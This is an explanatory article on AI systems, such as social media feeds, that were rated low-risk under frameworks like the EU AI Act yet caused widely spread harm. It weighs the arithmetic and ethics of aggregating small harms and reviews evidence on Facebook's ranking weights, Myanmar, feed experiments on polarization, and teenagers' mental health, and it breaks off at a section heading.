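# AI systems that were rated low-risk and caused large, widely spread harm

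## What a low risk rating is and what makes a harm diffuse

Risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and sets stricter legal requirements for the more dangerous ones. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is the first comprehensive law of this kind. Such a law depends on sorting systems correctly, because the maker of a system in the lowest class has no duty under the Act to assess its risks, keep logs or arrange human oversight. Harm from such a system can build up for years before anyone outside the company has a reason to investigate.

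Six kinds of AI system raise this problem: social media feeds that rank political posts, social media feeds that teenagers use, automated content moderation, credit scoring, software that recommends rents to landlords, and general-purpose chatbots. For each one, lawmakers or operators treated it as low-risk at some point, or nobody considered how risky it was. Researchers, regulators and litigants later linked each to harm that is slight or unlikely for most individuals but large when summed over everyone exposed. The evidence for those links is much stronger for some systems than for others.

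### The AI Act's four tiers

In *Artificial intelligence act*, the Council of the EU describes four risk tiers, which determine a system's legal duties. Uses with *unacceptable risk*, such as social scoring, are illegal. *High-risk* systems, such as software for recruiting staff or granting loans, may go on the market only if they meet strict requirements on testing, transparency and human supervision. An annex to the Act, the high-risk list, names many of these uses. *Limited-risk* systems mainly have transparency duties. For example, a chatbot has to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. That duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), by the European Commission, the EU's executive. *Minimal-risk* systems have no specific duties. No list defines this tier, which includes any system that the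 other rules don't cover. The Commission puts the vast majority of AI systems now used in the EU in this tier.

The Act defines risk, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The number of people exposed is not a separate factor. A regulator could include it by reading "severity" as the severity of all the harm taken together, but the definition doesn't require that reading. Scale does matter in the same article's definition of "systemic risk", a term the Act reserves for the most capable general-purpose models, because that risk depends partly on a model's reach. During negotiations, the European Parliament also wanted to define "significant risk" partly by a risk's ability to affect "a plurality of persons", in draft wording that Digital Policy Alert reproduces. The final Article 3 contains no such definition.

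In its press release *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024), the Commission gave recommender systems and spam filters as examples of minimal risk. A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, as a social media feed does. The Commission said it put these systems in that category because they pose minimal risk to citizens' rights and safety. Eight months earlier, in *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, it had promised them a "free-pass".

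Official accounts do not fully agree on how to rate recommender systems. *AI Act enters into force*, a second Commission notice from the same day in August 2024, gives spam filters and video games as examples of minimal risk and leaves out recommender systems. *Risk levels*, a page by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, puts recommendation algorithms in the limited-risk tier but also lists personalised product suggestions among the applications that present no particular risk. None of these documents is law, so while they are good evidence of how officials thought about recommender systems in general, they are weaker evidence of how a court would classify a given feed. A feed with a low rating under the AI Act may still be regulated, because the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, places duties on the largest platforms.

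### Who does the rating

A low rating can come from a law, as with the recommender systems in the Commission's announcement, or from a company, when its staff decide that a product or a change to it is safe enough to launch. A system can also be rated low by default, because nobody assessed its risk. Much of the minimal tier is rated this way, since a system can enter it without any official having considered it.

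The source of a rating affects how people might find a mistake in it. Legislators publish their categories, so critics can dispute them. Outsiders usually learn of an operator's judgement only when documents leak or a court orders their release. If nobody rated the system, there is no reasoning to examine, and investigators have to start from the harm and work backwards.

Most of the harms in the six cases began before the AI Act existed. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and the duties for uses on the high-risk list will not apply until 2 December 2027, so the Act's tiers did not cause these harms. The cases can still help test whether someone applying the Act's idea of risk at the time would have flagged these systems as risky, and whether the current law classifies them sensibly.

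### Diffuse harm and its arithmetic

Diffuse harm is spread over very many people and is small or unlikely for each of them but large in total. Its opposite, concentrated harm, is severe harm to identifiable people, such as a wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match. A simple way to compare the two is to multiply the number of people exposed by the chance that each suffers a loss and by the size of that loss. The figures below are invented.

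| Example | People exposed | Chance of loss for each | Size of loss | Expected loss per person | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 1,000 | 10% | €20,000 | €2,000 | €2 million |
| Diffuse, small for each | 100 million | certain | €1 | €1 | €100 million |
| Diffuse, unlikely for each | 100 million | 1 in a million | €1 million | €1 | €100 million |

An assessor who considers one person at a time will rate the concentrated example 2,000 times higher than either diffuse example, but one who adds up the losses will rate it 50 times lower. Both use the correct probability and severity, and they differ only in whether they multiply by the number of people.

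Adding up euros ignores the fact that losing €20,000 can ruin a household, while losing €1 ruins nobody. In the concentrated example, about 100 people lose €20,000 each, and in the first diffuse example, 100 million people lose €1 each, so there are about a million small losses for every large one. Anyone who thinks the concentrated example is worse must hold that one loss of €20,000 is worse than a million losses of €1, and some people do argue for that view.

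Multiplying a small loss by a large number of people also multiplies any error in the estimate. If the true loss per person is 50 cents rather than €1, the total falls by €50 million, which is 25 times the expected loss in the concentrated example. Benefits multiply in the same way, so a total that counts only losses is incomplete. If a product costs each user €1 in one respect but is worth €2 to them in another, its operator can fairly reply that the benefit outweighs the loss.

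Legal scholars have drawn a similar distinction. Smuha's *Beyond the Individual* (2021) separates individual, collective and societal harm. LSE's *Visualising societal harms of AI* (2023) explains that collective harm, in this scheme, affects people who share some characteristic and amounts to a sum of individual harms. That is close to diffuse harm. Societal harm, such as damage to the democratic process, is more than a sum of individual harms, so the arithmetic in the table cannot measure it. This limits what the table can show about political feeds, where people worry about elections and public debate as well as how each user feels.

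In *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) used this distinction to criticize EU law. It argued that the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and product safety rules aim mainly at technical risk, identifiable individual harm and illegal content, so they largely miss risks from lawful products that accumulate through repetition and scale.

### Many people at small risk

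Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, made the same point about disease in 1985, that many people at small risk may produce more cases than a few people at high risk. His example was Down's syndrome. Mothers aged 40 or over had the highest risk, between 13 and 35 per 1,000 births depending on age, but they had only 1% of all babies and 13% of the babies with the syndrome. A programme aimed only at them would have missed most cases. Mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per 1,000, but they had 51% of the babies with the syndrome because they had 78% of all babies.

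The same pattern appears in dementia. *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, by Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, followed a population for 29 years and found that most dementia cases came from people at normal risk, and that most people at high risk did not develop dementia in that time. But *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* notes that when a disease arises mostly within a high-risk group, concentrating on that group can be the more efficient strategy. Which strategy works better depends on how the risk is distributed, and that has to be measured.

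A high-risk list for AI resembles the medical strategy of finding the people in most danger and protecting them. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, a paper from October 2026, attributes that strategy's intuitive appeal to its focus on those who seem most likely to benefit. Measures for a whole population offer each participant very little, so it is hard to win support for them even when they would prevent more disease. The parallel with AI holds best for rare and severe harms, because each of Rose's cases was a serious condition in one identifiable person. Rose's figures do not show that a hundred million trivial losses deserve the same concern.

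Rose also observed that researchers usually find a cause by comparing people exposed to it with people who are not, which is impossible if everyone is exposed. This problem bears on the evidence in every case below. Rose's example was soft water, which may raise deaths from heart disease. Researchers could find no relation within Scotland, because everyone's water there was soft. It appeared only when they compared towns across the United Kingdom. Similarly, if nearly every teenager uses a ranked feed, comparing heavier with lighter users may miss much of what feeds do to teenagers as a group. However, an effect that is hard to detect is also hard to distinguish from no effect.

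### Whether small harms add up

Moral philosophers have long disputed whether small harms should be summed at all. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that tiny effects on very many people count. His best-known example has a thousand torturers, each with one victim. In the "Bad Old Days", each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on a machine attached to his victim. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together they inflict severe pain. Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. If imperceptible effects could never make an act wrong, these "Harmless Torturers" would be innocent, which Parfit thought absurd.

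Parfit's Harmless Torturers example often fits technology less well than it seems to, because every victim in it ends up in agony. It suits cases where many small harms fall on the same person. Sanchez (2018) used it that way for pile-ons on social media, where several hundred mocking comments can crush someone even though each one does little. A company that costs each of 100 million people one euro is more like Parfit's Single Torturer, who works alone, finds a thousand victims already in pain from natural causes, and makes each one's pain imperceptibly worse. Parfit was inclined to call this wrong but admitted that many people disagree, so he preferred to condemn the Harmless Torturers for what they do together.

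Parfit argued that a harm can be real even if nobody notices it. His example is a thirsty man who receives water a thousandth of a pint at a time. Suppose that thirst cannot ease by an amount too small to notice. Then each addition after the first tenth of a pint leaves his thirst at least as bad as before. If these comparisons carry over from step to step, his thirst after a full pint is at least as bad as after a tenth of a pint, which is false. Parfit concluded that suffering can change by amounts too small to notice. Shrader-Frechette (1987) objected that the case for such harms treats pain as the model for all harm and assumes that comparisons of pain carry over from step to step. The objection has little force for money, because a tenant who overpays by a euro has one euro less whether or not anyone notices. It has more force for moods and political attitudes, where a small measured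 change may not reflect anything that anyone minds.

Critics of aggregation, the adding up of harms across people, start from cases like that of Jones, which the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon described in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Bertram quotes the passage in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006). Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, suffering extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him at once by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, or wait up to an hour until it ends. Scanlon says they should free him at once, however many people are watching. On his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and only individuals can object to a principle. No viewer has a complaint remotely as strong as Jones's, and nobody experiences the viewers' combined disappointment. Bertram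 doubted that most people would share Scanlon's intuition.

Applied to the table, Scanlon's reasoning puts the people who might lose €20,000 ahead of any number of people who lose €1. Scanlon did let numbers break ties between equal burdens, and let them count when one burden is not much smaller than another. Parfit, in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, replied that this was still too restrictive. In one example, Jack and a million others will all die at 30, and doctors can give either Jack 40 more years or everyone, including Jack, 5 more years each. If only the strongest individual complaint matters, the doctors should give Jack his 40 years, which Parfit called clearly false. He thought utilitarians were right to count people but wrong to ignore how badly off those people are. A regulator could likewise count everyone affected while giving extra weight to those who start out worst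 off.

The dispute takes a different form for harms that are severe but unlikely. In the table's last row, no one's expected loss is more than €1, yet about 100 people will lose €1 million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a split among contractualists over whether to judge such a risk by each person's prospects beforehand or by what actually happens. Scanlon first favoured judging by what happens, and later moved towards prospects or a mixture of the two. If outcomes count, the 100 victims have the kind of complaint that contractualists take most seriously, and it doesn't depend on adding up small harms. So an opponent of aggregation has much weaker grounds for discounting a rare catastrophe among a chatbot's hundreds of millions of users than for discounting a one-euro overcharge.

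### How the cases were chosen

Each of the six systems meets two conditions. While it was in wide use, someone with the power to rate it treated it as low-risk, or nobody rated it. There is also enough evidence of harm to debate, from experiments, audits, internal documents or court records. Credit scoring is included, although it is now on the AI Act's high-risk list, because lenders used it long before any such list existed. The cases were chosen for their bad outcomes, so they cannot show how often low ratings fail.

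The same questions apply to each system. Who rated it low-risk, and on what grounds? What steps lead to the harm, and is it small for everyone or severe for a few? How strong is the evidence, especially where nearly everyone is exposed and no clean comparison group exists? How does the operator respond, including about benefits that would have to be weighed against the harm?

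## Social media feeds and political conflict

When Facebook changed the formula behind its News Feed in January 2018, no AI law applied, and only its own employees were in a position to rate the risk. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told users that the change would be good for them. Just over a year later, political parties in several countries told Facebook that the new feed had made their campaigns nastier. Experiments on feeds have since found little or no effect on users' political attitudes. These results conflict with the parties' complaints less than they seem to, because the experiments measured effects on people who read posts, while the parties were describing effects on people who write them.

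### How a feed ranks posts

Most social media users have more posts waiting than they will ever read, so platforms rank them. Most platforms use engagement-based ranking, which puts first the posts that the user is most likely to click, comment on, share or keep watching. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes the procedure in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023).

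The software starts with a fast, rough filter that cuts the available posts to a few hundred candidates. For each candidate, a machine-learning model then estimates the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. It bases these estimates mainly on how similar users have reacted to similar posts. Next, the software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and adjusts the total for how close the user is to the person posting:

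score = closeness × (weight of a like × chance of a like + weight of a comment × chance of a comment + …)

Finally, the system sorts the candidates by score, with some corrections, such as stopping one prolific poster from filling the feed. The model learns the probabilities from data, but employees choose the weights by hand, so the weights reflect what the company wants more of.

Facebook's 2018 formula used a measure called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Its weights became public in 2021, in documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had disclosed to US authorities. According to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on those documents, a like earned one point, and an emoji reaction or a reshare with no added text earned five. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30, and a comment could qualify just by containing five different words or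 symbols.

Facebook used these points to measure how much interaction the feed produced. In Narayanan's reconstruction from the leaked documents, Facebook applied the same weights to predicted reactions when ranking posts. The example below uses his reconstruction with invented probabilities.

| Reaction | Weight | Friend's puppy photo: chance | Points | Attack on a politician: chance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
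| Like | 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 2% | 0.10 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 1% | 0.05 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.5% | 0.15 | 2% | 0.60 |
| **Score** | | | **0.35** | | **0.77** |

The user is five times as likely to like the photo, but the attack scores more than twice as high, almost entirely because the user is more likely to comment on it. The formula gives a furious comment the same weight as a kind one, and in 2018 it gave an angry-face reaction the same weight as a heart.

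The closeness adjustment had the opposite effect, because Facebook multiplied the points by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. If the friend's photo keeps its full score of 0.35, the attack still scores higher when a fellow group member posts it (0.385) but lower when a stranger does (0.231). The formula therefore favoured friends, as Facebook had promised. But *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a further component, "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares would probably share it or comment on it, so posts could gain points by provoking people far from the original poster.

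### How Facebook judged the risk

Zuckerberg justified the change with research suggesting that passively consuming media was worse for people's well-being than interacting with friends, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. The change also had a second motive, according to the documents that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

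Staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. Metz reports that they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and studied how extra likes and comments affected people's posting. A spokeswoman said Facebook also ran three tests on a subset of users before launch. A company could do all of this without learning how the weights would affect politics. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research nonprofit, observed that the internal note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

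Few people at Facebook questioned ranking itself. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin quote an employee's May 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?" The employee answered "Probably" and remarked that colleagues often took ranking's value "as an article of faith". They had some reason to believe in it, because people used Facebook less wherever the company turned ranking off.

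In November 2018, a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed, an online publisher, got more clicks when they drew more negative comments, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. In April 2019, two researchers reported what European parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new formula had led it to go from half negative posts to 80% negative. Spanish parties had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

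None of this is strong evidence of causation. A party that campaigns viciously has a motive to blame the platform, the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and BuzzFeed's business depended on Facebook traffic. The parties also had no comparison group that kept the old formula. But parties in different countries gave much the same account, and it is what one would expect from the weights. An outside report from 2019, cited in Nieman Lab (2021), also found that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns.

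In spring 2020 Facebook removed downstream MSI for posts about civic and health topics, after tests showed that this reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on fixes for problems that staff blamed on MSI, proposed extending the change to other posts. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

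Facebook cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 in 2020 and planned to cut that of the angry face to zero that October. Comments kept a high weight. Narayanan suspects that this made matters worse because divisive posts attract many comments, but no public document shows whether it did. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave predicted comments and shares less influence over political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Wall Street Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Facebook had in effect raised its risk rating of the feed for political posts, more than three years after launch.

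Facebook denied that ranking was the source of political division. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, noted that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a good argument against blaming the feed for all political division, but it doesn't rule out that the feed added to it.

Staff also thought the risk varied by country. An undated internal post, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, announces a month-long test of three ways to slow down reshared posts in what the company called "At-Risk Countries". The aim was to find tools for crises that would work even where Facebook's software was poor at recognising harmful posts. One colleague commented that limiting long chains of reshares had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. The employees responsible for preventing violence evidently believed that ranking could make a dangerous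 situation worse.

### Myanmar

The most serious accusation against Facebook's feed concerns Myanmar, where the army attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in 2017. The attacks included killings, gang rape and the burning of hundreds of villages. This harm was concentrated on the victims, and only the exposure to hateful posts was widely spread, in a country that had about 20 million Facebook users by mid-2018.

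The 2018 weights cannot have contributed to the attacks of 2017. But Facebook's earlier formula also used likes, comments and shares, so engagement-based ranking could still have helped to spread hatred.

Three investigations addressed Facebook's part. The first was by the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar, which the UN Human Rights Council had set up and which reported in August 2018. The mission called the role of social media "significant" and described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet (quoted in Euronews, 2018). It also called the company's response "slow and ineffective". It did not say how much violence the posts had caused. It wanted that examined independently, and its detailed recommendations, which Sri Lanka Brief reproduced, asked the platforms to allow such an examination. Facebook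 admitted the same day that it had been "too slow to act", according to Opinio Juris' *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (2018).

Facebook commissioned and paid for the second investigation, *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), by the nonprofit consultancy BSR. BSR kept editorial control. Its staff visited Myanmar twice, consulted about 60 people there and interviewed Facebook employees. They found that a minority of users were trying to exploit the platform to undermine democracy and incite violence. In its summary, Facebook (2018) accepted that it had not done enough before 2018 to prevent this.

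BSR ranked harms by several factors and, unlike the AI Act's definition of risk, listed the number of people affected separately from how serious the harm was for each victim. But it concentrated on activists, marginalised groups and others who faced the most severe risks, rather than on the general population. It also warned that its work was not an audit and that it had not examined all of Facebook's data. Among other things, it recommended that Facebook research how hate speech spread in Myanmar.

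Amnesty International made the strongest claim, arguing in a 2022 report that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that the company had contributed substantially to the atrocities. One of its examples is a post from 2013, still on Facebook when Reuters found it in 2018, that called for fighting the Rohingya as Hitler had fought the Jews. The five years the post stayed up are good evidence that moderation failed, but weaker evidence of how many people the feed showed it to. Facebook's lack of moderation in local languages is a separate fault from its ranking.

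None of the three could measure how much violence there would have been with a different feed. To estimate that, an investigator would have to know who saw which posts, whether the ranking or another user's share had brought each post to them, and what those people would have done otherwise. Facebook had at least some of the records needed for the first two, but nobody can observe the third. The evidence indicates that Facebook carried incitement to a very large audience and acted late, but how much its ranking added is unknown.

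### Experiments on users' attitudes

Researchers can isolate the effect of ranking by randomly assigning people to different feeds. Many such experiments measure *affective polarization*, how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Researchers often ask people to rate their feelings towards each party on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100 and take the difference.

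The best-known experiment took place during the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones for a random group of users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) reports that these users engaged less with the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists other experiments on Meta's platforms that minimised reshares, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. Those experiments also found no effect on polarization.

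Critics questioned whether the ranked feed in this comparison was Facebook's normal one. Meta took emergency measures around the election, and a draft report for the congressional committee on the attack of 6 January 2021 lists dozens of steps to demote certain content. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) notes that platforms often change their algorithms during major elections. If the emergency measures had already made the ranked feed calmer, comparing it with a chronological feed would understate the effect of ordinary ranking. The result still holds for the feed Americans had at the time, but applying it to an ordinary month is risky. Without a third group on the usual formula, the attitude surveys cannot show how much difference the measures made.

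Later researchers found ways to work without a platform's permission. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts on X, formerly Twitter, up or down users' feeds if they expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After ten days, moving these posts down had narrowed the gap between users' ratings of the two parties by about 2 points on the 100-point thermometer. Moving them up had the opposite effect.

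X lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, as they report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). Of the 4,965 who completed the final survey, roughly three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand and a quarter the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the ranking both on and off.

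Switching the ranking on moved people to the right on policy and news questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all these questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. Party identity and affective polarization did not change, and switching the ranking off had no significant effect on any political attitude.

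Only about 1,200 of the nearly 5,000 participants started on the chronological feed and could show the effect of switching the ranking on, so the main result is less firm than the full sample suggests. These people had deliberately turned down X's default, so they may also react differently from other users. The effect came mainly from Republicans and independents. Still, the shift in the overall index was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). In the researchers' data on feed content, the ranked feed showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed.

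In the largest and longest of the independent experiments, Stray and colleagues tried to improve ranking rather than turn it off. Their analysis covered six months around the 2024 US election and 9,386 people who had installed a browser extension for Facebook, Reddit and X. Some kept the default feeds, and the others got one of five alternatives. The first promoted constructive posts, and the second also demoted insults and outrage. The third added news from a range of credible sources. The last two replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged party stereotypes and the other with posts that would appeal to both sides.

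Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD, which included a fall of about 1.5 points in the thermometer gap. Two of them, the one that added news and the one that demoted outrage, had significant effects on their own, of just over 0.04 SD each. Support for partisan violence and empathy for the other side did not change. People spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, which weakens the idea that a less divisive feed always reduces the time people spend on a platform. However, users reported somewhat worse experiences, especially those who got the extra news or the posts that challenged stereotypes.

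### Why the results differ

Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation for their lopsided result that may also account for the null result at Meta. A ranked feed introduces users to accounts they don't follow, and some users then follow them. In the experiment, people newly exposed to the ranking were more likely to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds afterwards contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Users still follow these accounts after the ranking is turned off. Nearly all of Meta's users had spent years with ranked feeds before the 2020 experiment began, so a chronological feed would still have shown them posts from a set of accounts that the ranking had helped to shape.

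The explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers could not rule out that people who had chosen a chronological feed differed in personality from those who had not, and they called for tests on other platforms. If they are right, experiments that switch ranking off will systematically miss its lasting effects, because both groups have the same past exposure to it. This is a version of Rose's problem with soft water.

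Differences between platforms also matter. People use X for politics more than they use most other networks, and its ranking depends on its owner's preferences. The direction of the effect may depend on time and place. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argued that the ranking promotes whatever engages people, which happened to be conservative content in that setting but could be other views elsewhere. The studies also tested different treatments. A chronological feed removes the ranking but still shows whatever one's contacts post, while Piccardi's extension targeted hostile posts directly, so its clearer effect on hostility isn't surprising.

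The largest gap in this research is the effect of ranking on what people post. If a party doubles its attacks because the formula rewards them, everyone who follows that party sees more attacks, whether an experiment has assigned them to a ranked or a chronological feed. Comparing the two groups misses this effect. Narayanan points out that tests on users assume each user's behaviour is independent of everyone else's, and that collective harms violate this assumption. Facebook's own tests before launch missed the same effect. When the company tries a formula on a small share of users, a party has little reason to change its campaign, so the formula looks safer in the test than it will be after the full launch.

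In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news site where each participant's clicks and highlights changed the order of articles for later participants. People with extreme views highlighted articles more often than moderates did. When the site gave highlights a large bonus and personalised the ranking by political leaning, articles popular with extreme users rose in the list, and users with more moderate views then read them more. This suggests that a vocal minority can influence what other people read. It doesn't show that the reading changed anyone's opinions, and the participants chose from a list of articles on a purpose-built site, not a real feed.

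### What 0.03 standard deviations could mean

An effect of 0.03 SD is tiny for an individual. Suppose polarization scores follow a bell curve and engagement-based ranking raises everyone's score by this amount. A person at the 50th percentile of the original scores would move to the 51st. A randomly chosen person with the ranked feed would be more polarized than a randomly chosen person without it about 51 times in 100.

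Among 100 million users, about 1.2 million would move from below the old average for hostility to above it. The number of extremely hostile people, defined as those more than 2 SD above the old average, would rise from about 2.28 million to 2.44 million, a 7% increase.

But these people have only crossed a line on a scale, and most of them have barely changed. Whether that is a harm depends on its consequences, and Stray and colleagues acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether affective polarization leads to support for undemocratic behaviour or violence. The calculation also assumes that everyone shifts equally. The same average could arise if 3% of users moved by a full SD and the rest did not move, which would be more worrying. A shift of 0.03 SD in hostility also does not show how many votes would change.

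The estimate is uncertain. It passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance but apparently not the stricter 1% one, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The researchers also tested ten main outcomes. If none had changed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one would pass the 5% threshold. All five alternative feeds pointed towards less polarization, which is reassuring, but they shared a control group, so the five results are not independent.

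Stray and colleagues compare the fall of 1.5 thermometer points with the long-term trend in the United States, where the gap between the parties has grown by about 0.6 points a year. By this comparison, better feeds would reverse two and a half years of growth. This doesn't show that feeds caused that much growth, because the experiment measured only how much five new designs could reduce polarization compared with today's feeds. A good design might reduce hostility that came from television or from the parties themselves.

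The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a design for everyone. The measured effect was probably smaller because their extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, and gave politicians no reason to write differently. If the Polish party's account of 2018 is right, politicians' response could matter more than anything the experiment could measure. Only the platforms could test that, by changing the feed for a whole country and comparing it with similar countries that kept the old one.

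## Social media feeds and young people's mental health

Between 2004 and 2006, Facebook opened to students at one US college after another, and economists later used the different dates to estimate how its arrival affected students' mental health. They found a small average harm. Experiments in which adults quit social media also point to a small harm. The evidence on teenagers, the group lawmakers worry about most, is weaker, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

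Courts and regulators have acted while researchers still disagree. In August 2024 the European Commission gave recommender systems as an example of minimal risk under the AI Act. Eighteen months later, acting under the Digital Services Act, it provisionally concluded that TikTok needed to change the basic design of its service, which is built around a recommender system. In the United States, two juries found against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on consecutive days in March 2026.

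### How the features hold attention

TikTok's main screen, the For You feed, is a stream of short videos that software picks for each user. Infinite scroll loads new videos before the user reaches the end, so the feed has no natural stopping point. Autoplay starts each video automatically, so users don't have to choose to watch it. Push notifications prompt people who have closed the app to return. Instagram, Facebook and YouTube have similar features.

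In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission argued that a constant supply of new content "rewards" users, feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode", which could lead to compulsive use.

Personalisation can also narrow what a user sees. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, describes a "rabbit hole" as a process that gradually draws users into a narrower and sometimes more extreme stream of content. For example, a girl might pause on a video about dieting. The software treats the pause as a sign of interest and recommends a similar video. If she watches that one too, whether from curiosity or worry, more follow. The same process gives someone learning the guitar more guitar lessons. The suspected harm comes from repetition, so it could occur even if every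 dieting video complies with the platform's rules.

### What the companies knew

Frances Haugen's 2021 disclosures included Instagram's research on teenagers. In a 2019 slide published by the Wall Street Journal, the company's researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both sides were relying on weak evidence, because the survey had no comparison group and asked teenagers how Instagram affected them, which is hard for anyone to judge.

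Meta also had some evidence from a 2020 study called Project Mercury, which it ran with the survey company Nielsen, according to court filings made public in November 2025. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs accused Meta of burying this result, and Meta said it had ended the project because the method was flawed. A one-week study has serious limits, but the result gave Meta a reason to run a better one.

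Some of the internal documents that jurors saw in Los Angeles in 2026 were about recruiting children. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes one that urged Meta to bring in "tweens" if it wanted to win over teenagers. According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. These documents are good evidence that Meta wanted children's attention, but not that it believed using Instagram harmed them. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, argued that other internal documents showed that executives knew of harm.

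Zuckerberg told the jury that people would not keep using a product if they felt they were having a bad experience. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a paper by Bursztyn and colleagues, suggests one reason they might keep using it. In an experiment, college students wanted payment to leave TikTok or Instagram while their fellow students stayed, but on average they would have paid to have everyone leave, themselves included. Someone afraid of being left out may keep using an app they wish did not exist.

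The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their risks every year, so TikTok has had to rate its own risks in writing. In its 2025 report, according to Isola, TikTok judged harm from "Online Engagement Risks" to be likely and its severity medium-high. It rated the overall risk medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. TikTok's scale differs from the AI Act's, but TikTok evidently doesn't regard the harm as negligible, since it rated it likely.

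That single rating covers long sessions, runs of similar videos, comparison with other people and dangerous challenges, for both adults and teenagers, so readers cannot tell how TikTok rated the risk of runs of similar videos for a 14-year-old. TikTok's main safeguard against these runs is software that avoids recommending several similar videos in a row on sensitive themes. But to support the lower rating, TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that the safeguard deals with videos that break no rule, so the number of removals does not show whether it works.

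### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

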